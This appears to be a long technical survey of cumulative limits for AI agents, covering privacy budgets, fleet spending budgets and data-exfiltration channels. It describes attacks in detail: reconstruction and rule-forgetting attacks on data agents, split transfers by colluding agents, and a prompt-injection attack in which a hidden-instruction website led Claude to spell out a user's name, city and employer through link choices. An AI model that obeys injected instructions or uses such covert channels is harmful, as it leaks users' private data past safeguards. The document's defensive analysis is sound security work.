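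Snowflake's documentation warns that someone who makes enough queries could work out a value from an individual row, and it recommends aggregation policies for partners the data's owner already trusts. An agent that reads text from outsiders does not fit that description well.

### Noise and the privacy budget

If exact totals are the problem, the database can give slightly wrong ones. In *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, Dinur and Nissim (2003) worked out how large the errors must be to protect privacy. In their model, each of $n$ people has one secret bit, such as whether they have a certain disease. For each query, the database counts how many people in a chosen set have the disease and adds some error to the answer.

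Dinur and Nissim proved that if the errors are much smaller than $\sqrt{n}$, a user can reconstruct almost all of the secret bits from a feasible number of queries. The user searches for a list of bits that fits all the answers. A list that is wrong about many people will conflict with at least one answer by more than the error allows, so any list that fits must be nearly right. For 20,000 people, $\sqrt{n}$ is about 141, so changing each count by 5 or 10 would offer little protection against a user with enough queries.

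The amount of noise a database needs thus depends on how many questions it answers. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, makes this relationship precise. A randomised procedure $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two databases $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's data, and any set $S$ of possible answers,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in S].$$

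When $\varepsilon$ is small, every answer is almost as likely with a given person's data as without it, so an answer reveals little about that person.

Privacy losses from separate queries add up. If two queries have parameters $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, together they are $(\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2)$-differentially private. An operator can therefore set a total for all queries, called a privacy budget. *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) compares it to money that a designer divides among the parts of a system. OpenDP, an open-source project, teaches a version in which the software subtracts each query's $\varepsilon$ from the budget and refuses to answer once too little remains.

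This is a numeric limit, like a row cap, but it restricts how much the answers could reveal about any one person. It holds no matter who does the subtraction or where, because nothing a user does with the answers afterwards can increase the privacy loss.

The drawback is that the answers are less accurate. A standard method adds random noise with an average size of $\Delta/\varepsilon$, where $\Delta$ is the most that one person can change the answer. In the tax example, suppose nobody can owe more than $1 million and the budget is $\varepsilon = 1$. If the analyst divides the budget equally between the two queries, each total is off by $2 million on average. The analyst can then learn almost nothing about a payment of $316,500 by subtracting one total from the other, and the totals are still within about 4% of their true values.

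The totals get worse as the analyst asks more questions:

| Totals requested | $\varepsilon$ for each | Average error | Error as a share of $48.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | $2 million | 4% |
| 10 | 0.1 | $10 million | 21% |
| 100 | 0.01 | $100 million | 207% |

More refined theorems make this less severe. If the operator accepts a small probability that the guarantee fails, the total loss over many queries grows roughly with the square root of their number. Counts are also more accurate than sums of money, because one person changes a count by at most one. With ten counts under the same budget, each is off by about 10 on average. An error of that size hardly matters for a group of 20,000 but makes the count useless for a group of 12.

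Snowflake also offers differential privacy. It tracks the total privacy loss for each user or group of users, and once their privacy budget runs out, their queries fail until the budget refreshes. Snowflake's *Adjust privacy controls* recommends first checking the range of values the operator has declared for each column, since a wider range needs more noise.

The privacy budget refreshes so that analysts can keep working, but they still know what they learned last month, so a patient user can eventually learn more than one budget allows. Snowflake argues that real attackers are weaker than the ones in academic papers, and that customers rarely attack because they could lose access to valuable data. This is reasonable for a business partner with a contract, but less convincing for an agent that might be following an outsider's instructions, since the outsider has no access to lose.

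If all employees reach the database through the agent's one account, they share one budget, and a busy analyst can use it up for everyone. Giving each employee a separate budget prevents this, but several of them can then pool their answers to learn more than one budget allows.

Operators also have to know what a product's guarantee covers. In 2025, NIST published guidelines on evaluating such guarantees, partly because vendors may claim that their software makes it impossible to identify anyone.

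### Reconstruction tests on six data agents

Wang and colleagues tested whether current data agents reveal protected records through permitted queries. They devised 14 attack techniques and used a language model to write 25 attacks for each, 350 in all. In 2026 they ran these attacks on four open-source agents (DataInterpreter, DB-GPT, DeepAnalyze and LAMBDA) and two commercial ones (Databricks Genie Code and BigQuery's conversational agent). They also repeated all 350 attacks on DB-GPT with three other language models. They left out three techniques for BigQuery's agent because it supports only SQL, the standard database query language. This made 3,075 tests in total.

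Two of the techniques reconstruct protected data from queries that the policy allows. In the first, the attacker plans the queries and sends them one at a time. In the second, the attacker gives the agent a broad objective, and the agent plans the queries and combines the answers. In the table's third technique, a long session leads the agent to stop following a rule. Each figure is the share of 25 attacks that succeeded, so 4% means one attack succeeded.

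| System | Attacker plans the queries | Agent plans the queries | Agent forgets a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Databricks Genie Code | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| BigQuery agent | 12% | 12% | 24% |
| DB-GPT with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44% | 40% | 44% |
| DB-GPT with Gemini 3 Flash | 32% | 4% | 28% |
| DB-GPT with GPT-5.2 | 28% | 8% | 12% |
| DB-GPT with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 8% | 12% |
| Range across the four open-source agents | 8–44% | 20–40% | 0–64% |

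Databricks did best, with only one of 50 reconstruction attempts succeeding against it. Six succeeded against BigQuery's agent and 21 against DB-GPT with its original model. An attack counted as a success if it had any unauthorised effect, even within a single response, so these figures don't measure how much protected data leaked.

The zeros also call for some caution, because a system that failed 5% of the time would still pass all 25 tests more than a quarter of the time. The tests applied five variants of each attack technique to five databases, which covers different kinds of attack but is not a random sample of what attackers do.

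The results for DB-GPT are the most informative because only the model changed. All three replacements resisted attacks better than DeepSeek-V3.2, and the improvement was largest when the agent had to plan the queries itself. With Gemini 3 Flash, for example, those attacks succeeded only 4% of the time, but attacks in which the attacker wrote the sequence of queries still succeeded 32% of the time.

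One plausible explanation is that a model can recognise a suspicious objective when someone states it outright, but miss it when the attacker splits it into separate queries that each look harmless. If so, improving the model's judgement helps least against attackers who plan carefully. The experiment can't settle this, because it counts an attack as blocked whether the model refused the objective or tried and failed to carry it out. Developers have also released stronger models since.

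Wang and colleagues attribute the success of these attacks to missing controls on what the agents disclose, such as minimum group sizes, query budgets and differential privacy. Their tests therefore do not show how well these controls would work in an agent. Denning and colleagues' results suggest that a minimum group size alone would not stop a determined user.

### Rules that the agent forgets

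The last column of the table shows a simpler failure. At first, an agent refuses to return tax records for individual transactions because its instructions forbid it. The user then asks for many long but harmless analyses. After enough of these, the user asks for the forbidden records again, and the agent returns them.

Wang and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. The context window has a fixed size, so query results can push the instructions out of it. The instructions can also remain in the window but influence the model less, because they are a small part of a very long text.

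The technique worked in 6 of 25 attempts on BigQuery's agent and in 0% to 64% of attempts on the open-source agents. The 0% was for DataInterpreter, which often failed to connect to the database, so it isn't evidence of good security. Databricks' agent resisted every attempt. When it blocked attacks, it often cited the policy it had to follow, and Wang and colleagues infer that its instructions stay in force throughout the session. They recommend that developers keep security instructions permanently in the context. This prevents the instructions from dropping out, but other text the model reads may still outweigh them.

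The database can enforce the rule on tax records itself. If the agent logs in with the user's rights, the database will refuse a forbidden request no matter how many times the agent repeats it. A rule against working out one taxpayer's payment from several totals is harder to enforce this way, because ordinary database permissions don't take earlier answers into account. Wang and colleagues call for controls that track everything an agent has disclosed over a session, but they did not build or test any.

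## Fifty purchasing agents, each under its own spending cap

A running total is easier to keep for money than for disclosures, because two payments of $300 always add up to $600. Yet many agents have only a cap on each payment. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) simulates a company with 50 purchasing agents, each of which can spend up to $50,000 per order. Every order stays under the cap, but the company's potential losses average 2.4 times the amount it is willing to risk. A cumulative limit can prevent this if it covers all the agents' combined spending and takes effect before payments go out.

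### Counting over a period

A cumulative limit has to specify a period, and programmers have three standard ways to do that. Suppose an agent may spend $500 a day.

| Method | How it works | Most the agent can spend in any 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | One counter, which returns to zero at midnight | $1,000 |
| Sliding window | Before each payment, the software adds up the previous 24 hours | $500 |
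| Token bucket | An allowance of up to $500 that refills steadily at $500 a day | Almost $1,000 |

The fixed window needs the least storage because the software keeps only a single number. But the total resets at midnight, so an agent can spend $500 just before and another $500 just after. A sliding window prevents this, but the software has to store the time and amount of every recent payment.

A token bucket with capacity $b$ and refill rate $r$ allows spending of at most $b + rt$ over a period of length $t$, so a smaller capacity gives a tighter limit. With a capacity of $100 and a refill rate of $500 a day, the agent can spend at most $600 in a day and no more than $100 in a single payment.

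### A transfer in two parts

An agent can get around a cap on single payments by splitting a large one. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent with a daily limit of 500 credits that transfers 350 and then tries to transfer 300. A check that compares each transfer separately with the limit approves the second, because 300 is less than 500. The paper's guardrail records the first transfer, adds the second to get 650, and blocks the second because the total exceeds the limit.

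The test included 30 split transfers, 30 attempts to change the rules and 30 legitimate payments. Five language models produced usable runs. The memoryless check stopped half of the attacks by four of the models and 98% of those by the fifth. A language model acting as judge stopped between 43% and 100% of attacks. The guardrail that kept a running total stopped every attack and approved every legitimate payment.

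The attempts to change the rules matter because tracking an agent's total spending is useless if the agent can raise its own limit. In this test, changing the limit required privilege level 10, and the agent had level 1.

The guardrail uses a logic solver to check each action against a set of written rules, hence the "provably secure" in the paper's title. For a spending limit, the proof is one addition and one comparison, so an ordinary counter would give the same answer. The proof also covers only the rules that somebody thought to write. The rule here totals each agent's transfers separately, so one agent can send 350 and another 300 without either breaking the rule.

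### Fifty agents and one price alert

In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's main simulation, each agent buys supplies for a different product line, and none is trying to cheat. The agents normally buy independently, but a supplier's price alert gives them all a good reason to buy at the same time.

The company is willing to risk $250,000 over a trading day. The simulation measures what the company would lose on each purchase after cancelling, returning or reselling whatever it can. On average, the company recovers 75% of an order's value, so a $20,000 order puts about $5,000 at risk.

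Each run lasts 1,000 time steps. At each step, an agent normally has a 0.05% chance of proposing a purchase, but this rises to 5% for the 50 steps after the alert. On average, the fifty agents together make about 24 proposals in normal conditions and 125 in the 50 steps after the alert. The median order is about $15,000, well below the $50,000 cap.

Each agent also has a limit on how often it can buy. Every purchase was within the per-order caps and rate limits, yet the fleet exceeded the company's tolerance in all 300 runs. Exposure averaged 2.4 times the tolerance, or about $600,000.

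With ten agents, the same limits kept the company within its tolerance. Exposure grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents, reaching 9.7 times the tolerance with 200 agents and 48 times with 1,000. The last figure is less dramatic than it looks, because the simulation holds the tolerance at $250,000 and a company with 1,000 purchasing agents could probably afford to risk more. Still, an operator who sets a cap for each agent and keeps adding agents is raising the company's total limit, perhaps without noticing.

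### Reserving before buying

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's remedy is an "irreversibility budget", a running account of how much the company could lose through actions it can't fully undo. All the agents draw on it. A $20,000 order would go through these steps:

1. Trusted software outside the agent identifies the type of action from the tool and the service it calls. The agent can't label a final purchase as refundable. If the software doesn't recognise an action, it uses the most expensive type that could match.
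2. The software sets a charge, which is the loss that such an order should stay below 95% of the time. In the simulation this is 52% of the order's value, or $10,400.
3. It checks whether the charge fits within the budgets of the agent, the workflow the agent is part of, and the tenant, meaning the company that owns the agents.
4. If the charge fits all three, the software reserves it in all three at once. Otherwise it refuses the order.
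5. When the purchase goes through, the software confirms the reservation as spent. If the purchase falls through, it cancels the reservation and the money becomes available again.

For each budget $B$, the rule is

$$\text{reserved} + \text{spent} + \text{new charge} \le B.$$

With invented figures for the balances, the check might look like this:

| Budget | Limit | Already reserved or spent | Total with this order | Result |
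|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | $30,000 | $8,000 | $18,400 | Fits |
| Workflow | $100,000 | $71,000 | $81,400 | Fits |
| Company | $250,000 | $243,000 | $253,400 | Exceeds the limit |

The software refuses the order even though the agent and its workflow have room to spare.

A shared budget lets a busy agent use what the others don't spend. Dividing the $250,000 equally would be simpler, but each agent would get only $5,000, and a typical $15,000 order has a charge of $7,800. An agent couldn't place even one such order, including on days when the other 49 bought nothing.

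The fourth step has to run without interruption because agents work at the same time. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which agents overspent, and tests one way this happens, in which several sub-agents check a shared budget at the same moment and each finds enough money left. Together they went over the cap in all 30 runs. When the program locked the budget during each check and reserved the money, none of 30 runs went over.

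Reserving ties up money because the software has to allow for the highest plausible cost. Khan's default method for predicting the cost of calls to a language model reserved four to six times what the calls cost. In *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for a system that runs agents, the software charges the full reservation if it can't find out what an action cost.

A payment provider might charge more than the agent requested, so *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives each payment its own spending limit, for example through a single-use virtual card. The software records the payment in its ledger before it asks the provider for the card. Total charges can't exceed the budget if the card limits add up to no more than the budget, the provider enforces each limit, and the provider accepts no charge without a card or similar instruction.

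An agent may also hand part of its work to another agent. In *Concordat* (2026), a software library for agents, the first agent gives up whatever allowance the second receives, so they can't both spend it. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could transfer minus $100 and gain $100. The developers fixed this in the next version.

In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation, the shared budget kept the company within its tolerance in all 300 runs. The average exposure was 0.48 times the tolerance, because the software charges 52% of an order's value and the average loss is only 25%. The result depends on correct charges, and the researchers knew the true distribution of losses because they had chosen it.

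### Splitting orders under a shared budget

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also simulated an attack in which colluding agents tried to move $1.5 million by splitting it into orders below the cap. The per-order caps let the whole amount through, and the company's exposure rose to 3.9 times its tolerance. The shared budget let through $459,000 however finely the attackers split the transfer, because ten orders of $5,000 count the same against the budget as one order of $50,000.

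The theft of $459,000 is still large. At 52%, the charge on it is about $239,000, which used nearly the whole day's budget and left little for honest agents. The budget doesn't distinguish thefts from purchases. Limiting each agent to 5% of the shared budget reduced the theft to $200,000.

### Whose total the software keeps

A total for each agent is only as effective as the operator's control over who can create agents. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) describes a system that scores the risk of each request and records what each agent has done. The system temporarily locks out an agent after three refusals within ten minutes.

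Fernandez tested this with 1,000 agent identities that each made ten high-risk requests. The system refused the first three from each identity and then locked it out, so the attacker got 3,000 tries, and $N$ identities would get $3N$. Fernandez writes that an attacker could "execute" this many requests, but counts them all as refused in the experiment, so none was a successful transfer. The refused requests could still help an attacker find a gap in the rules.

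Some requests did succeed in another experiment, where up to five agents asked to make transfers involving the same shared account. With the thresholds in that test, the system approved two requests from each agent, sent the third for human review and refused the fourth, so $N$ agents got $2N$ approved transfers. Fernandez presents this as a strength, because agents that work together gain no more than their separate allowances. But the same linear growth took the purchasing fleet to 48 times its tolerance. If an attacker can easily create identities, a limit on each one hardly restricts the total.

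A total can also be too broad. An earlier version of Fernandez's system counted all of an agent's recent requests together. After 11 harmless reads of public data, the system refused a financial transfer that it would otherwise have sent for human review. The new version keeps a separate count for each combination of agent, action and resource. This prevents the false refusal, but an agent can now avoid the rate threshold by spreading its requests over several resources.

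It makes more sense to attach the total to whatever the operator wants to protect. To limit the money leaving one account, the software should add up every transfer from that account, regardless of which agent made it. Fernandez similarly suggests counting refusals for each resource across all agents, but leaves this to a future version. A busy resource could reach such a limit through ordinary use, so the operator would have to allow for normal traffic when setting it.

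### Limits that act after the effect

Some operators use a circuit breaker, which tracks losses and halts all the agents once the total reaches a threshold. It doesn't need a prediction of what an action will cost, but it can only react to losses that have already happened. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler found that with a breaker set at the company's tolerance, losses reached 1.03 times that amount if the breaker detected every loss immediately, and 2.2 times if losses took 50 time steps to show up. The delayed breaker was barely better than having none, which led to losses of 2.4 times the tolerance, because the burst of buying was over by the time the breaker detected it.

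Real payments make this harder, because halting an agent doesn't recall payments it has already requested. *TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a travel company whose agent requests a $200 hotel payment and gets no reply. The company pauses the agent, but the payment may still be waiting at the provider, or it may have gone through and the reply was lost.

Nandi and colleagues proved conditions under which the company can be sure no more payments will happen. It must record every payment before authorising it, stop authorising new ones, and then wait until each outstanding payment has either completed or become impossible. A timeout or a request to cancel isn't enough. To know how much it spent, the company also needs truthful reports from the provider about every recorded payment.

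Limits on data have the same timing problem. In *Step-Zero Attack*, Qin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents the location of a compressed file that expands to about 8 mebibytes, twice the experiment's limit on disk space. They tested 42 combinations of agent software and model, and 32 exceeded the limit. Of these, 26 did so before the model had seen any of the file's contents, so a guardrail that inspects what the model reads would have been too late. The agents didn't know about the limit, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents obey limits.

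Qin and colleagues then compared several ways to enforce the limit, with 50 tests of each:

| Method | Tests within the limit | What happened in the other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the size stated in the file | 30 | The file expanded to as much as 512 mebibytes |
| Watch the disk and stop the program when it passes the limit | 0 | It stopped at up to 4.5 mebibytes and left files half unpacked |
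| Count the bytes during unpacking, and keep the files only if they all fit | 50 | n/a |

Checking beforehand doesn't help if the check relies on a figure the attacker supplied. The disk watcher is a circuit breaker with a very short delay, and it came close to keeping to the limit but never did. Only the last method counted the real quantity before making the result permanent.

When Qin and colleagues installed this method for live agents, one of 28 still exceeded the limit. It ran the original unpacking program by its full file path, which bypassed the replacement, so the check did not meet Anderson's requirement that it run on every access. The method also limits each call separately. As Qin and colleagues point out, two calls that each stay under the limit can exceed it together, so an operator still needs a running total.

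### What the budget refuses

A shared budget also blocks useful work. In the purchasing simulation, all the ordinary orders before the price alert went through, but only 14% of the orders during the burst did. Ordinary demand already used about 85% of the budget, so little was left when the alert came. The agents had good reason to buy then, so the company presumably missed some good purchases.

The burst also blocks ordinary orders afterwards, because the agents can't buy anything until the budget renews. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tried letting an authority outside the budget approve up to 50 more actions in each period. This brought approvals after the burst back up to 93% and added $75,000 of exposure, which the software recorded separately as an approved exception.

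With the budget raised to twice the tolerance, exposure exceeded the tolerance in up to 33% of runs. Halving the budget instead still let through 93% of ordinary orders, so a cautious company might accept a smaller budget.

One runaway workflow can use up the budget that all workflows share. In one test, this left another workflow able to complete only 48% of its work. Capping each workflow at 60% of the total budget raised that to 89%.

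An attacker can exploit a renewing budget by waiting, just as with a fixed window. When an attack was spread over three periods, a budget that reset each period let through 72% of the attempted amount. A single budget for all three periods either blocked ordinary work or made no difference.

### When the charge is wrong

The software can add up its charges correctly and still allow too much if the charges are too low. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler halved them, the company exceeded its tolerance in 32% of runs, but the ledger would not have shown a problem because the recorded total stayed within the budget. Setting charges too high is safer because the error is easier to notice. At four times the correct level, the agents could make only 5% of the purchases they proposed, by value, and somebody would soon complain.

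Charging different amounts for different types of action helps when the actions are classified correctly. With a mix of refundable and final purchases, it let the agents do 1.8 times as much business as they could under a cap on the total purchase price. But when colluding agents got their final transfers classified as refundable, they moved $1.0 million, and the company exceeded its tolerance in 77% of runs. Whoever classifies the actions therefore needs as much protection from outside influence as the ledger.

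A charge that is accurate for one purchase may be too low for a hundred purchases at once. If every agent buys the same goods during a price spike, they may all have to resell them into a falling market. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated this by cutting the average recovery during the burst of buying from 75% to 25%, and the company exceeded its tolerance in 59% of runs. At the usual charge of 52%, a full budget of $250,000 covers about $481,000 of orders. Losing 75% of that would cost the company about $361,000.

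The software can raise its charges when it detects a burst, but it has to be quick. With a delay of five steps in a burst of 50, the company still exceeded its tolerance in 39% of runs, and with a delay of ten steps the detector made no difference.

To see whether real agents act together like this, the researchers analysed records from two public tests of AI agents. In one test, agents working on different tasks read the same planted instruction, and on average 84% of them took the same kind of external action. This supports the assumption that a shared trigger makes many agents act alike, but it doesn't show how much that would increase their losses.

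### From dollars to customer records

Per-agent limits on record lookups add up in the same way. Suppose a company with 20,000 customers has 50 support agents, and each may look up 1,000 customers a day. Twenty of them could go through the entire customer list in one day without any agent exceeding its limit. A shared limit of, say, 2,000 different customers a day would prevent this, whichever agents made the requests.

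Reserving works for queries too, with one advantage over payments. The software may not know how many customers a query will return, so it reserves the maximum. It can then run the query, count the customers and release the unused part before the agent sees anything. If the result is too large, the software can discard it without revealing any of it.

Once the data reaches an outsider, however, the company can't get it back. In the purchasing simulation, the company can return or resell goods, so a typical order costs it only a quarter of the order's value. A recipient of customer data may promise to delete it, but the company can't check for copies. The charge for a disclosure should therefore include no discount for recovery.

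A daily reset is also harder to justify for disclosures than for purchases. A company can sell or hedge yesterday's purchases to reduce its risk, but an outsider who received 2,000 customers' records yesterday still has them today, just as an analyst remembers earlier answers after a privacy budget refreshes. A daily limit on disclosures slows a leak and gives staff time to notice it, but only a total that never resets limits how much can leak overall.

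Disclosures are also harder to add up than dollars. A simple sum can be too high, because sending someone the same address twice reveals nothing new. It can also be too low, because disclosures can reveal more together than separately. A list of names with customer numbers may be fairly harmless, and so may a list of medical complaints with customer numbers, but anyone who has both can match each person to a complaint. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler suggest that data may need its own budget alongside the one for money, because the two kinds of loss are hard to convert into a common unit, but they did not test such a budget.

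The company also has to decide when an agent's use of customer data counts against the limit. A purchase counts against a spending cap when the payment goes out, but an agent that looks up a customer hasn't yet disclosed anything to an outsider. If the software counts every lookup, the support agents will reach the limit through routine work. Counting only data that leaves the company avoids this, but the software then has to recognise customer data after the model has reworded it and watch every route by which the data could leave.

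## A fetch tool that opens only addresses it has been given

An agent can leak a user's data through an ordinary web request. To open a page, the agent has to send the site the page's address, and websites commonly log those addresses, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains. If an attacker gets an agent to request an address that ends in the user's name, the site's owner can read the name in the log, even if no such page exists.

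Anthropic built a rule against this into its web fetch tool, which lets Claude read web pages and PDFs and became available to developers in September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* (2025), Claude is "not allowed to dynamically construct URLs", meaning it can't make up web addresses. Anthropic also warned that some risk remained, and recommended the tool only for trusted environments or non-sensitive data. In July 2026, Ayush Paul published an attack that got private facts out of Claude's chat app using only addresses that the rule permitted.

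### A rule about where an address came from

The tool opens an address only if it has already appeared in one of these places:

- a message from the user
- the result of a tool that the developer's own software runs
- the results of an earlier web search or fetch

Most communication blocks list the permitted destinations, but this tool permits almost any site and checks where the address came from. Attackers usually get an agent to collect private data, encode it and add it to the end of an address on their own site. Willison pointed out at the tool's release that this attack doesn't work here, because the model has just written the address and it doesn't appear in any permitted source.

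Willison also noticed that this restriction is weaker in the many applications that paste outside text, such as an incoming email, into the user message they send to the model. Any address in that text then counts as one the user supplied.

### The coffee shop website

Paul's attack used the third source on the list. He built a website for a fake coffee shop and used hidden instructions to convince Claude that it had to find the user's profile by following links, one for each letter of the alphabet. Each link led to a page with a new set of links, so Claude spelled out the user's name one letter at a time, and the site's log recorded the letters in order. The rule allowed every request because every address came from a page that Claude had already fetched.

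Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, reports that Paul extracted the user's name, home city and employer, which the chat app had from its memories of past conversations. The site showed the instructions only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude's fetch tool, so a person checking it in a browser would not have seen them.

Paul had never told Claude his home city. According to the blog post *The Read-Only Lie* (2026), Claude inferred it from the name of a high-school hackathon. A rule that kept home addresses out of Claude's memory would therefore not have protected the city, just as blocking the payments table did not protect the information about unpaid bills in the support agent's notes.

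Anthropic fixed the flaw by stopping the tool from following links it finds in fetched pages. It did not pay Paul a bounty, saying it had already identified the problem internally. Anthropic's public documentation listed earlier fetch results as a permitted source of addresses in 2025 and still did in about June 2026, shortly before Paul published the attack.

### How much a choice can carry

Information theory measures a choice in bits. A choice between two equally likely options carries one bit, and a choice among $N$ options carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits. For 26 links, that is

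$$\log_2 26 \approx 4.7 \text{ bits}.$$

This is just enough for one letter, so a 12-letter name takes 12 requests and at most 56 bits. More generally, an agent that makes $k$ choices among $N$ links can follow $N^k$ different paths, so its choice of path can carry up to $k \log_2 N$ bits. Real names carry less than the maximum because some letters are much more common than others.

Each of Paul's pages had 27 links, one for each letter and one for a hyphen. *The Read-Only Lie* estimates that sending the name, employer and city took about 30 requests, which could carry about 143 bits in total. That is only about 18 bytes, but it was enough to identify the user.

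The rule did make leaking data slower. The fetch tool accepts addresses of up to 250 characters. If an agent could freely choose 200 of those characters from a set of 64 symbols, such as letters, digits and a few punctuation marks, each would carry 6 bits.

| What the agent can choose | Most it can reveal in one request |
|---|---|
| 200 characters of the address | 1,200 bits |
| One link out of 1,000 | 10 bits |
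| One link out of 26 | 4.7 bits |
| One link out of two | 1 bit |

Under the rule, the agent needed 12 requests to send a name that would have fitted easily into one address it composed itself. But the rule did not limit the number of requests, and the attacker decided how many links each page offered. Even a single choice between two links is enough to reveal whether the user has ever mentioned a particular illness.

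Security researchers call a path like this a covert channel, meaning one that carries information although nobody intended it to. The term comes from a 1973 paper by the computer scientist Butler Lampson on how to stop a program from leaking the data it works with. In Paul's attack, the designers meant links to let Claude read websites with several pages, but the attacker used them to spell out information.

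A rule on the form or origin of an address can't close such a channel. The site in the attack offered every letter to every visitor it identified as Claude, so none of the addresses contained a private fact when the site offered them. Claude revealed the private information by choosing which link to open. How much a request reveals therefore depends on what else the agent could have opened and why it chose as it did, and a per-call check of the address alone can't account for either.

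*The Read-Only Lie* lists possible channels other than links, including the timing, order and number of requests. Even an agent with only one permitted address can reveal one bit of information through whether it opens that address.

### What each repair costs

Anthropic's repair was one of several possible ones. Each leaves a different channel open and takes away something that people use the tool for.

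| Repair | What can still leak | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore links in fetched pages | A choice among search results and addresses in users' messages | Following a reference, or turning to page 2 of an article |
| Permit only listed domains | A choice among pages on those domains | The rest of the web |
| Cap the number of fetches | Up to $\log_2 N$ bits per fetch | Research that needs many pages |
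| Serve only stored copies of pages | Nothing through requests to the site, if the copies already existed | New, changing and rarely visited pages |

If the tool ignores links in fetched pages, an attacker can no longer plant a set of links and read data from which ones the agent opens. Much less can leak through the addresses that remain. If a search returns ten pages, the choice of which to open carries at most 3.3 bits, and an attacker who owns only one of the ten learns only whether the agent opened it. The main exception is a weakness Willison noticed in 2025: if an application pastes an outsider's email into the user's message, the tool can open any links the outsider put in it.

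A domain allowlist is stronger if nobody can use the listed sites to collect data, though Willison calls finding such sites "a tricky proposition". *The Read-Only Lie* suggests a compromise, in which the agent follows links only on domains the user has named in the conversation. This would stop an attack from a site the agent found by itself, but it wouldn't help a user who asked Claude about the coffee shop by giving its web address.

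A cap on fetches is easy to set too high. One example in Anthropic's documentation uses a cap of five. Five choices among 26 links can distinguish 11.9 million possibilities, and with 1,000 links on each page, five choices carry about 50 bits, almost as much as the 12-letter name. A cap that applies to each request separately also resets with the next request. A cap of five would still have interrupted Paul's attack as he ran it, after the first few letters of the name.

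A request that the tool answers from a stored copy never reaches the site. Anthropic's tool already keeps copies to save time, but it goes to the live site when it has no copy, and it can't have a copy of a page that an attacker's site generates for one visitor. To close the channel, the operator would have to refuse every page without a copy and collect the copies independently of the agent's requests. Otherwise, making the copy would reveal to the site the same information as a visit by the agent.

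OpenAI combines automatic checks with requests for user approval. It says ChatGPT decides whether the user must approve a link based on what OpenAI has learned about websites by scanning them for search results. If a site's owner has asked OpenAI not to catalogue it, ChatGPT asks the user to approve every link there. A mechanism called Safe Url is meant to detect requests that would send information from the conversation to a third party. OpenAI says the system then either shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way.

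This keeps more of the web usable than Anthropic's fix does. It would probably have flagged Paul's links, since no catalogue contains pages that a site creates on request. The protection then depends on the user's answer, and the first request would have shown only a single letter. In Anthropic's study of human approval, most of the paid testers approved a plainly dangerous command.

An operator could instead look for suspicious sequences of requests. Paul's attack made about 30 requests in a row to one site, each for an address one character longer than the last. *The Read-Only Lie* proposes a detector for such sequences but notes that online manuals can produce similar ones. To reduce false alarms, the detector would also require that each step add a single character and that the requests come unusually fast. It might catch a copy of this attack, but the site's owner chooses the addresses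 and could use ones that don't visibly spell anything out.

### The rule on the developer platform

Anthropic's fix evidently applies to the chat app but not to every product with the tool. According to the current developer documentation, including the Chinese edition, *網頁擷取工具* ("Web fetch tool"), the tool still accepts addresses from fetched pages by default and has no default cap on fetches. Developers can now use the `url_sources` setting to turn off any of the permitted sources or to accept addresses only from particular tools. A developer who excludes earlier fetches as a source gets roughly the same protection as users of the chat app.

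After Paul's report, Anthropic also applied the rule to Managed Agents, a service that runs agents on Anthropic's servers for customers. According to the *Claude Platform release notes*, since 7 October 2026 these agents can fetch only addresses that have already appeared in the session, including in pages they fetched earlier. Anthropic says this "reduces the risk of data exfiltration". It does, because agents can no longer fetch addresses they compose themselves, but it leaves open the kind of channel that Paul used.

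This default is defensible because an agent that reads public software manuals needs to follow links and may have no private data to leak. But the developer has to recognise when an agent handles anything private and change the setting. Since 20 October, a customer's administrators have also been able to turn web fetch off for the whole organisation or restrict it to certain domains. For Managed Agents, the domain restrictions also cover redirects, where a permitted address forwards the agent to another one.

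Another new check rejects addresses that seem to contain a password or an access key, unless the developer or the user supplied it in their own text. This helps against an agent that sends a whole key at once, but not against one that spells out the key using links that each stand for one letter, because those links contain nothing the check can recognise.

The current documentation also describes a way around the ban on composed addresses. On the developer platform, an address counts as given if it appears in the output of one of the developer's own tools, and some tools repeat what the model wrote. If Claude runs a program that prints an address, that address becomes a tool result, which Claude may then open. An agent with such a tool can again put private data directly into an address and send out hundreds of bits per request instead of a few.

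Managed Agents don't have this gap, because the service ignores addresses that appear only in the output of such tools. Other developers can close it with `url_sources`, by listing either the tools to exclude or the only tools to accept. If they list exclusions, any tool they add later automatically becomes a source of permitted addresses. A list of accepted tools avoids this, because a new tool doesn't count until someone adds it.

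## Five products whose permitted channels carried data out

Communication blocks that check the destination of a request or message can also leak data. Between September 2025 and May 2026, security researchers demonstrated such leaks in five commercial products. In all five, they used prompt injection to make the agent send data by a route that the block permitted. Their reports describe no thefts from real customers.

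### How makers build a communication block

A domain allowlist specifies the sites an agent may contact. Before the agent's software opens a connection, the enforcement point compares the site's host name with the list and blocks the connection if no entry matches. An entry such as `*.example.com` matches every name that ends in `.example.com`. The comparison usually ignores the rest of the address, which identifies the page, form or file on that site.

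Some products add a list of forbidden sites. According to Google's *Allowlist / Denylist*, the browser in its coding tool Antigravity checks each host name against a list of dangerous sites on Google's servers, and denies access if it can't reach those servers. The allowlist is a text file on the user's computer, which the user can edit.

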